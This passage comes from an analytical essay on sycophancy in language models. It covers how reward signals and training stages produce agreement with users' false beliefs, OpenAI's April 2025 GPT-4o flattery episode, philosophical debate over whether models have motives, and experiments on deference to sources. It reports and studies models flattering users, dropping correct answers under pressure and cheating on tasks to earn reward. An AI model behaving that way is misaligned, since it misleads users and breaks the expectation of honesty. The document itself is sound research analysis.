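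If the penalty is strong, agreement rises when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. If it is weak, a few replies with extreme scores can determine whether agreement rises. Suppose that every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually warm and well written, score 5. Agreeing replies have the lower average, and with a strong penalty (β = 10) agreement would fall from 30% to 29%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.5) it would rise to about 97%, nearly all of it from the high-scoring replies.

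The same analysis shows why counting raters' choices is not enough to predict the result. Suppose raters favour the agreeing reply by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten and reject it by 98 to 2 in the tenth. Agreement wins most of the comparisons, but the reward model would give it the lower average score because the one large loss lowers the average more than the nine narrow wins raise it.

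Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and correcting replies did on the rest. The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

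This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the theorems assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the two-reply example with a gap of 1, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 30%. To apply this penalty, the developer would need to detect agreement reliably during training, and it is difficult to tell a neutral reply from a soft endorsement.

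### Agreement before preference training

The formula describes how preference training changes an existing rate of agreement, but not where that rate came from. Researchers can investigate its origin when developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Earlier findings conflicted on how training affects a model's agreement with users. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A repeat of one of those tests on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no such tendency. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes the behaviour as worsening with instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests.

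Yao and colleagues explain much of the conflict by distinguishing between following a claim already in the prompt and giving up an answer after the user objects. They put multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every pretrained model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and shifted further when the endorsement came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced between half and all of the shift that the professor's endorsement produced. That sentence contains no endorsement, so a large part of the effect comes from the letter appearing in the text, which a wish to please would not readily explain.

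When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while the finished chatbots changed more than half of their least confident ones. In the Tülu 3 family, this effect was strongest just after training on example dialogues, and training on preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage of training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three published tests to measure agreeable behaviour in three families of small open models at different stages of training. Each cell of the table gives three figures, in order, for the pretrained model, the model after training on example dialogues, and the model after training on preferences. Higher percentages mean more agreeable behaviour.

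| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating the user in personal matters | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Training on preferences increased the behaviour in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest jumps in validation came from training on the example dialogues. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the final stage of training, which rewards answers a program can check and uses no human preferences.

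The pretrained models in the top row abandoned correct answers far more often than those Yao and colleagues tested. The methods probably account for some of the difference. Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals that escalated to supporting arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues simply objected without giving a reason to change the answer. The fall along the top row is also hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues found that later training makes models hold their answers more firmly, so a model may change its answer less often even though the user's claim influences it just as much.

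Raters' preferences still contribute to the results. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, and used it to score the training data. In all three model families, the replies marked as preferred scored higher on average than the rejected ones. The example dialogues had similar average scores in most cases, but there were 7 to 43 times as many. Other chatbots wrote a sizeable share of these dialogues. Those chatbots had themselves gone through preference training, so raters' tastes may have reached the new models indirectly, though Yang and colleagues could not trace this. The three families were also trained on preferences without a separate reward model, so the results may not carry over to the RLHF of large commercial systems.

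*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In one test, a user confesses to baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The researchers supplied the assistant's verdict on this act, and the user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. For the chatbot Hermes 3, the probability of reversing the verdict was 12% after the neutral remark and 94% after the opinion.

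In most of the training histories, the model already yielded in this way before the later stages. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra probability of yielding to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after its developers added instruction-style text towards the end of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when the model was trained on the example dialogues. Later training typically raised or lowered the average by about 0.11, depending on the model.

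Later training largely determined which questions a model yields on. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions the finished model yields on. Using a differently trained model from the same pretrained base removed only 19%. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that rewards favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. Such rewards could change which questions a model yields on without much changing the average.

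Premise 4 is still consistent with this evidence because it mentions training data and design as well as reward signals. Most of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey endorsed the narrower claim that RLHF is the main cause, but the evidence from these open models supports that claim much less.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reward signals seem to have mattered more in the best-known case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made its replies markedly more agreeable. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

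OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can click. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding the behaviour in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

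The reward formula shows how this could happen. The numbers here are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the weights. Suppose that the main signal scores a correcting reply 0.5 points higher than an agreeing one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 1 point higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the correcting reply scores 0.35 higher overall, and with β at 0.5 training would reduce agreement from 30% to about 18%. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher overall, and training would instead raise agreement from 30% to about 34%. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the result even if both signals stay the same. The thumbs data also came from people judging replies to their own messages, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect raters to favour agreement most.

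Germani and Spitale describe the episode differently. They write that OpenAI's statement "showed that human raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive and non-confrontational answers", and that the reward model had learned from this that such answers were better. In its two posts, OpenAI mentioned neither raters hired to compare replies nor a reward model that had learned to score cheerfulness highly. It did discuss feedback from ChatGPT's users, who could be counted as raters, but it claimed only that this feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and treated it as one of several changes that may have contributed.

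The error doesn't affect premise 4, since a change in reward signals is still the explanation. But Germani and Spitale's version leaves out OpenAI's decisions. Users had responded well in small-scale trials, some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, and no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account is also an "early assessment" by the company responsible, and no published experiment removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed remains uncertain.

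### Selection for approval and aiming at approval

OpenAI also wrote that the updated model "aimed to please the user". Taken literally, this credits the model with a goal, as Georgetown Law's description of chatbots does. The account of training supports only the claim that it selected for replies people approve of.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often confuse the claim that reward shaped a model with the claim that the model values reward. A model shaped by reward need not value it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing its task over doing the task without getting the reward. If an agent is rewarded for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza.

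The equivalent for a chatbot would be to choose approval even when that means abandoning its usual way of earning it. Suppose the user in case A says he is fairly sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but adds that he loves being corrected. A model that aims at approval would have a reason to correct him, while one that has only acquired the habit of endorsing users' stated beliefs would still agree. The two would behave alike in ordinary conversations, so telling them apart takes specially designed experiments.

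In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his argument to a family of training methods that includes PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF. Critics reply that current language models do pursue reward, and they cite models that get high scores by cheating on their tasks. But cheating alone doesn't show that a model pursues reward, because training can also select for a habit of cheating. Turner's point is that the goal of getting reward needs separate evidence, and he leaves open that some models have that goal.

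The cuckoo is a clearer example of behaviour that has a reason no one has in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of its host's nest. The reason is that a chick without rivals gets all the food its foster parents bring. The chick doesn't know this, and neither did its ancestors. Cuckoos that pushed eggs out left more descendants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls reasons of this kind *free-floating rationales*.

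The praise in case B can have a reason in the same sense. If raters liked praise for proud authors, the model praises this author because people approve of such praise, and this explanation need not refer to anything inside the model. The comparison with the cuckoo is imperfect, since people take part in training a chatbot. A manager might know that agreeable replies bring customers back and choose the reward signals accordingly. The manager, rather than the model, would then have the reason in mind.

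Some philosophers think that describing evolved traits in terms of goals does more harm than good. In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) recounts how Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia" for treating the products of evolution as agents with agendas. Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given neither good examples nor an extended argument against a useful way of thinking. Another objection is that the rationale is redundant, because once a biologist has described which cuckoos survived and why, adding that the behaviour has a "reason" predicts nothing new. Similarly, for chatbots, "Raters scored praise higher, so training made it more frequent" contains all the information in "the model praises in order to win approval" except the claim about a goal, for which there is no evidence.

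### Whether an origin in training rules out a motive

So far the training account supports Germani and Spitale. But they also write that models "merely generate outputs shaped by optimization and statistical patterning", as if such shaping ruled out any aims. Human motives are also shaped by evolution and upbringing, and they are still motives. People evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but a man who crosses town for a cake does so because he wants it. Similarly, a girl whose parents praised her for sharing may grow up to be generous because she cares about other people's needs.

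*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes the agent during learning. People are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and acquire most of the rest from feedback during their lives, so learning a goal from feedback does not rule out having a motive.

The essay notes that a chatbot's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, whereas human learning never stops. This difference doesn't by itself rule out motives in a chatbot, because having a motive now doesn't depend on being able to acquire new ones. A man with severe amnesia, who can no longer form new habits, still wants his lunch and acts to get it.

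The reward formula would be the same whether or not the model had a motive. This is a problem for the argument that, because the formula already explains why agreement increased, it is simpler not to add a motive. Suppose 30% of a firm's staff flatter the director, and he dismisses people in such a way that a flatterer is 7.4 times as likely as a frank colleague to keep her job. About 76% of the remaining staff are then flatterers, by the same calculation as in case A. The calculation has no term for a wish to please, although many of these employees flatter the director precisely because they want to keep their jobs. It explains why flatterers became more common, but not why any one of them flatters.

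The formula also treats a chatbot as a list of possible replies, each with a probability. A model with a goal and a model without one could produce the same list, just as the systems in case B give the same praise. If both models earned the same reward in training, the reward would not favour either.

The training account shows that a model can behave agreeably without having a motive. A mild bias in feedback can produce this behaviour, and so can example dialogues full of warm replies or a tendency to repeat whatever the prompt has mentioned. Developers control some of the causes, such as the weight of each reward signal and the choice of example dialogues, and can act on them without knowing whether the model has a goal. The account gives little support to premise 2, because it explains how a model came to agree but leaves open whether training gave the model a motive. That depends on what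 a motive requires and on what happens inside the model when it replies.

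## Whether a language model can have motives or intentions

Germani and Spitale write that sycophancy implies "motives and strategic intent", which they say large language models "do not possess". Motives and strategic intent can occur separately. For example, an employee who praises a speech out of a sudden wish to be liked has a motive but no strategy. It is fairly safe to deny that the chatbot in case A has a strategy, since it has written only one reply. Under premise 2, the chatbot also has no motive, but philosophers disagree about that because they disagree about what a desire is.

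### Arguments that models have no motives

A language model continues text, and Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that people should keep this in mind before crediting it with anything more. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model supplies "Neil Armstrong" because those words are likely to come next in human writing. It completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" for the same reason. Only the people reading these answers see that the first states a historical fact and the second is a line from a nursery rhyme.

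Shanahan compares Bob, who tells his friend Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple question-answering program that tells her the same thing. Bob understands that Alice will hear his answer and that it will affect her beliefs. He also knows her interests and her opinion of him. His communicative intent, which is to let her know a fact, is based on all this. According to Shanahan, the program does not know that a person asked the question or that anyone will read the answer, so it has no such intent.

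Shanahan writes mainly about belief and knowledge, but the comparison also gives a standard for deciding whether a chatbot wishes to please. To want the approval of the man in case A, a chatbot would have to represent someone who could approve, which takes some social awareness. By this standard a simple chatbot has no such wish. It produces "You're right" after a man says he is fairly sure, and praise after an author says she is proud, because those replies are likely to come next.

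One can object that a true description of the mechanism does not rule out a description in terms of desires. A physiologist could explain Bob's answer by the activity of his nerve cells, and Bob would still have wanted to inform Alice. Shanahan considers a version of this objection, that a model might develop something worth calling knowledge while learning to predict text. He replies that the model cannot judge whether its words are true because it has nothing outside the text to check them against. This reply works better for facts about Africa than for approval. Users often express approval or disapproval in the conversation itself, by writing "thanks" or "no, that's wrong", and the model processes those words.

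Shanahan also says that a system built around a language model might one day deserve to be described in terms of beliefs and intentions. His denial covers only simple chatbots, while Premise 2 also covers the many chatbots that now search the web, run programs and read the results.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a more radical conclusion from an argument about language. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The word "bat" could mean a flying animal or a piece of sports equipment, and its meaning here depends on which she has in mind. If she means the animal and the object turns out to be a cricket bat, most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. What the speaker has in mind also matters in less obvious cases. "Malik is quite tall" is true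 of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone has the right intentions. They argue that models cannot have these intentions, partly because models learn from text alone and so have no information about what words refer to. On their view, what a model writes is therefore, strictly speaking, meaningless.

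Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view has odd consequences for both cases. "Moving" and "original", like "tall", depend on a standard, since a story can be original for a beginner but stale for a professional. If no intention fixes that standard in case B, there is no fact about what the praise means, and so none about whether it is exaggerated. In case A, on their view, the model has not agreed with the man, because it has not asserted anything. This would be awkward for Germani and Spitale too, since complacent agreement is still agreement. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the output seems meaningful and that people can learn from it, so researchers can still count the replies that readers would take for agreement or praise.

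*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that text always needs an intention behind it when it is produced in order to have meaning. If the wind blows a biography page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies still refer to him, because their words come from an author who referred to him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the photocopied page has an author whose intention settles what it means, whereas a model's new sentence about a bat has no such author.

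Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case that inheritance does not easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if the person who introduces it intends it to. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat the apparent reference as some evidence of intentions, although they concede that one could deny that the name refers at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in the opposite direction, concluding that the words mean nothing because the model has no intentions.

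Both arguments are about the intention to refer to something with a word, not the wish to please. That intention is a specialised one, and a dog can want the meat on the table without ever having had it. Even if models cannot intend to refer to anything, they might have simpler desires.

A stricter account would rule those out too. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, as beliefs, hopes, fears and intentions are. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which draws on John Searle, defines it as a relation between a subject and an object "as presented to that subject", for instance as threatening or desirable. Internal structure that represents the object is not enough. For the chatbot in case B to want the author's approval, her approval would have to seem desirable to it. If this requires a feeling, the definition seems to exclude the sleeping student who still wants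 her degree. A defender could reply that she will be able to feel the wish when she wakes, and that a chatbot never will. The case against motives in chatbots would then depend on a claim about experience that is at least as hard to establish.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a theory on which words are about things if the speaker produces them using a reliable mapping between its internal states and the world. A language model might meet that condition, but according to the review, this would not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The review draws the more modest conclusion that there is "no strong evidence" that models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that motives are absent.

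### Desires as good explanations of behaviour

People often say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Shanahan notes that nobody asks a watch to try harder next time, and he regards talk of what a device "thinks" as harmless as long as everyone knows that it is shorthand.

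*Interpretationists* go further. As Lederman and Mahowald define the view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They assess such a hypothesis by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers, and how easily people can derive predictions from it. If a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she will not want more after several cups but may well want some tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

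The usual objection is that this makes desires too easy to attribute, since one could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this explanation fails their tests. Our only evidence of when the apple wants to fall is that it falls, so the supposed desire predicts nothing. They give a similar answer about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules. Someone who talks to it for an hour may be convinced that it has desires, but they would be wrong even by interpretationist standards, because ELIZA's rules predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than desires do.

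Modern models are different because nobody can easily predict their replies from their parameters. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can explain this by the training data and the internal calculations, but it is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor and has general beliefs about professors. Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists therefore have a case for attributing beliefs and desires to models. They stress that having beliefs and desires requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence, since on many theories spiders and fish have them too.

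*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similar view on different grounds. It argues that the everyday practice of attributing beliefs and desires to models gives a provisional reason to accept such attributions, as long as one understands these states in undemanding terms. It recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

An interpretationist who allows that models have desires still has to check whether they have a desire for approval. "It wants approval" is easy to apply to cases A and B, but it predicts poorly elsewhere, since a model that scores high on one test of agreeable behaviour may score low on another. So the attribution is doubtful by Lederman and Mahowald's own measures.

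A narrower hypothesis, such as that the model wants to avoid contradicting people, fits case A better. But the alternative is now a plain generalisation, that the model tends to endorse what users assert, rather than an unusable calculation with billions of parameters. The generalisation is just as easy to use as the hypothesis and assumes less, so the desire is worth adding only if it predicts something the generalisation does not. For instance, a system that wanted to avoid conflict might change the subject when it could neither agree nor disagree safely.

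### Representations and dispositions to act

Many philosophers think that a system can lack real desires even if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. An audience might predict the movements of a radio-controlled puppet very well by treating it as wanting things, but the desires belong to its hidden operator. On this view, whether a system has desires also depends on what goes on inside it.

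Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, therefore look for two things: internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They survey four kinds of theory about what makes an internal state a representation:

- informational theories look at whether the state carries information about something;
- causal theories look at its causes and effects;
- structural theories look at whether relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they represent;
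- teleosemantic theories look at what the state has the function of representing, often because of a history of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on models' internal workings to argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. Teleosemantic theories require a history of selection, which training could supply. If an internal state helped a chatbot earn high scores because it tracked what authors hoped to hear, a teleosemantic theorist could say that the state represents those hopes.

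They find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. These dispositions matter more for premise 2, because a system can represent an author's hopes without wanting to satisfy them, just as an interpreter can know which compliment a diplomat would enjoy without wanting to please him. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, the chatbot in case A wants the man's approval only if it is disposed to do what would win it, given what it believes about him. One agreeable reply is little evidence of that disposition. Replies that changed along with the chatbot's beliefs about what he would like would be better evidence.

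The dispositions of a chatbot are also hard to determine. If a person says she wants to save money and then buys an expensive coat, we can compare what she did with what she said. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models in ordinary conversation have no strong distinction between action and communication. In case A, the chatbot gives two users opposite answers and does nothing else that would show which answer it believes, if it believes either.

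This obstacle may not apply to every system. *AI Wellbeing* is largely about *language agents*, which combine a language model with software for storing memories and carrying out plans. According to the paper, almost all the theories of belief and desire it surveys suggest that such agents can have both. These theories provide much less reason to attribute beliefs or desires to a chatbot that only answers questions about short stories.

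### Playing a part

Another view is that the motive belongs to a character the model plays. In later work with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, Shanahan compared a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. Human writing contains many helpful assistants, kind teachers and flatterers, and a model can produce the lines of any of them. In case B it produces the lines of an encouraging reader. Such a reader would want the author to feel good about her story, but it does not follow that the model wants anything.

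In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot may write that it has thought of an object and then answer every question consistently. But if the user regenerates its final reply, it may reveal a different object that fits the same answers. In that case, it had not settled on an object when it wrote that it had. Similarly, a chatbot could write "I want to help you with this story" without any commitment that would guide its later replies. Some newer models write private notes before they answer, and could settle on an object in those notes and stick to it.

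Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, sees a language model as a player in a conversational game, rather than as a speaker who, like a person, converses for reasons that come from wants and beliefs. A chess program that sacrifices its queen isn't being generous, because the sacrifice is only a move in the game. "Your story is moving" would likewise be a suitable move after an author's proud remark. A model of this kind might have one very limited goal, to make suitable moves, and none of the wishes that lead people to compliment each other.

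One objection to the comparison with acting is that actors have motives. Someone who plays a flatterer on stage intends to play him, and may do it for money, so role play seems to need a performer with intentions of their own. Shanahan can reply that this is only a comparison, and that a model can produce the text someone playing a part would produce without there being any performer.

A harder problem is that the character's motives may be enough to count as real motives. If the encouraging reader stays the same throughout a conversation and its apparent wishes predict what the chatbot writes, an interpretationist can say that the character has desires. In a comment on pauldfr's newsletter, a reader named Simon argues that talk of role play comes from a mistaken search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. He would attribute them to a separate agent in each conversation.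 The agent that praises the story in case B might then want to please the author, while the agent that reads the same story without her remark might want only to give a frank review. Both would run on the same parameters, so "the model wants to please people" would be wrong even if one of the agents wanted to please someone.

### Chalmers's quasi-desires

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a vocabulary for discussing models' apparent desires without first settling these disputes. In the lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that the models people talk to are at least "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition of quasi-belief from Chalmers's earlier paper, which has the same title as the lecture. To quasi-believe a statement p, a system need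 only be "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p (according to an appropriate interpretation scheme)". Quasi-desire has the same definition, with "desiring" in place of "believing".

Interpretationists use this condition as a theory of what real beliefs and desires are. Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, and a definition of this kind may be inconvenient but can't be false. Someone who thinks real desires require consciousness can therefore accept that chatbots have quasi-desires.

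Quasi-desires can still help explain behaviour. If the chatbot in case A quasi-desires the man's approval and quasi-believes that agreement will win it, one would expect it to agree, other things being equal.

Chalmers calls these states "cheap", because even a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner that has a map of a flat has a quasi-desire to travel around it. Congdon objects that ELIZA would also qualify, since one could interpret it as wanting to learn about its user, and so the term misses whatever makes current models different. Which systems qualify depends largely on what counts as an appropriate interpretation scheme. Lederman and Mahowald's measures would exclude ELIZA, though perhaps not the vacuum cleaner. Applying this widely is not a serious fault in a term meant to leave the hard questions open, but it becomes one if someone cites a quasi-desire as evidence of a real desire.

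Congdon's other objection is that a model's apparent beliefs and values are unstable. They reverse at once if a user tells the model to act as a villain, and he thinks "prediction" then describes the behaviour better than "belief". Chalmers answers a similar objection in the paper by saying that a core of consistent behaviour is enough, and that models lack quasi-beliefs only where they are inconsistent. This leaves it unclear whether models have a quasi-desire for approval, because their agreeable behaviour varies so much from one test to another. Congdon would rather say that models "predict" and "steer", verbs he takes from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In case B, the model would predict what a helpful assistant would write. To say that it also steers, one would have to name the outcome it steers towards.

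The sentence "the model quasi-desires approval" avoids claiming that the model really wants something. But it still implies that an interpreter would read the model's behaviour as a whole as showing a desire for approval rather than some other desire. That is an empirical claim, and the prefix "quasi-" is not evidence for it.

The prefix can also mislead in the opposite direction. A writer may use "quasi-desire" to leave open whether the desire is real, and a reader may take it to mean that models have only imitation desires, which Chalmers does not claim. The writer may also drop the prefix after the first page because it is awkward. In practice, "quasi-" marks an attribution as provisional, so a writer who wants to avoid attribution has to describe the behaviour in other terms.

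### Which motive to attribute

Even if models have motives, someone who calls the reply in case A sycophantic must still show that it came from the motive that word implies. We can make a reasonable first guess about an animal's motives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as the likely drives in most situations, so if a dog approaches unattended food, we can assume that it wants to eat. There is no such list for language models, and researchers disagree about which drives to attribute to them, if any.

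The reply in case A cannot settle what the chatbot wants, or whether it wants anything. On Stalnaker's definition, behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together, so the same reply can fit different desires if the beliefs differ too. The chatbot may want the man's approval and believe that agreement will please him. Or it may want him to have the right answer and take his confidence as a sign that he knows better. It may also have no relevant desire and tend to continue from whatever the prompt supplies.

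These explanations give different predictions when someone changes the conversation. In the table, "endorses" means that the reply says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

| Change to case A | Wants approval | Wants him to have the right answer, and trusts his confidence | Continues from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is fairly sure, but adds that he loves being corrected | Corrects | Endorses | Endorses |
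| He says he is only guessing, but would love it to be true | Endorses | Corrects | Endorses |
| Nobody holds the view, but the prompt mentions it as a possible answer | Corrects | Corrects | Endorses |

Each explanation predicts a different column of results, so testing all three changes could distinguish between them. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an answer shifted pretrained models towards it, which fits the last column for at least part of the effect.

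The predictions depend on assumptions about what the system believes. A chatbot that wants approval might have learned that people who say they love being corrected often don't, and it would then endorse the claim in the first row too. Several causes could also operate at once. Experiments on models' internal states may help to separate them, but a researcher would still have to decide which states count as desires.

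Most people would admire some of the possible motives in case B. A teacher who praises a beginner's weak story, for example, may want the beginner to keep writing. If the chatbot had that motive, its praise could still be bad advice, but calling it "sycophantic" in the everyday sense would be unfair, and "kind" would be more accurate. If the chatbot wanted approval, it would be a sycophant in Cotra's sense, but not in the sense of someone who flatters for advantage, since nothing in either case suggests what a chatbot would gain. So one can reject premise 2 and still agree with Germani and Spitale that "sycophancy", taken literally, is the wrong word for these replies.

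Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about these systems to deep-seated disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More transcripts will not resolve those disagreements. Someone who thinks that desires require a subject to whom things appear desirable, and that chatbots are not such subjects, can accept premise 2 outright. An interpretationist cannot accept it outright, and Goldstein and Levinstein think there is not yet enough evidence to decide. Germani and Spitale treat premise 2 as settled, but its truth depends on which of these theories is right.

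A description that does not depend on a theory of whether models have motives or intentions is useful because people who hold different theories can accept it. Shanahan, Lederman and Mahowald, and Goldstein and Levinstein could all accept the statement that a model endorsed a false claim in 40 of 100 trials. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might insist on saying that the model "wrote words that readers would take as an endorsement", but the count would still be 40.

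## What experiments show about why models agree

If a chatbot has the goal of winning approval, it should stop agreeing when agreement no longer earns approval, as when the man in case A says that he loves being corrected. It should also find new ways to please people, and its replies should depend on whose opinion is at stake. An employee who agrees with her manager in every meeting to win his approval will look for another way to please him if he cancels the meetings, perhaps by praising his report. She will also defer to him more than to a visitor whose opinion of her doesn't matter. If she agrees only out of habit, she may go on agreeing with everyone, and cancelling the meetings will not make her praise anything.

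None of these signs would be conclusive, because training can select for a habit of deferring specifically to users, or for several habits that all happen to please people. But if a chatbot showed none of them, even an interpretationist would have little reason to attribute the goal to it.

### The same claim from the user and from someone else

If the chatbot in case A agrees that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon because it wants the man's approval, it should matter that the belief is his. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions. Each prompt included a wrong answer from the user, in a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. This rate includes questions the models could not have answered correctly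 anyway, so some of the agreement may come from ignorance.

The team then attributed the same belief either to the user, who said he was an expert, or to an expert whom the prompt described in the third person ("they"). All seven models agreed more often with the user, by 13.6% on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority made almost no difference, changing no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4%.

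Both versions name the same wrong answer, so a model that only repeated letters from the prompt would treat them alike. These models responded to something about who held the belief. That could be a limited form of social awareness, but it could also be a learned response to the words "I believe". In ordinary conversation, people often answer that phrase politely, and a model could reproduce the pattern without representing anyone's attitudes.

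Someone who weighed the user's claim as evidence would trust a professor more than a beginner, whereas someone who wanted approval might flatter both. Wang and colleagues found that the three levels of expertise produced nearly identical activations in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that models do not encode expertise. That conclusion is too strong, because information about the user could be present elsewhere in the model without affecting these answers.

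In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) made a similar comparison with much more capable models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly by itself. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer that another model had ranked most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook or several experts who agreed. In another version, a lookup tool returned the answer.

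The models followed false claims from all these sources, and they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also adopted a source's answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. In one experiment, the user and an outside source, such as a professor, endorsed different wrong answers. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the more credible source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

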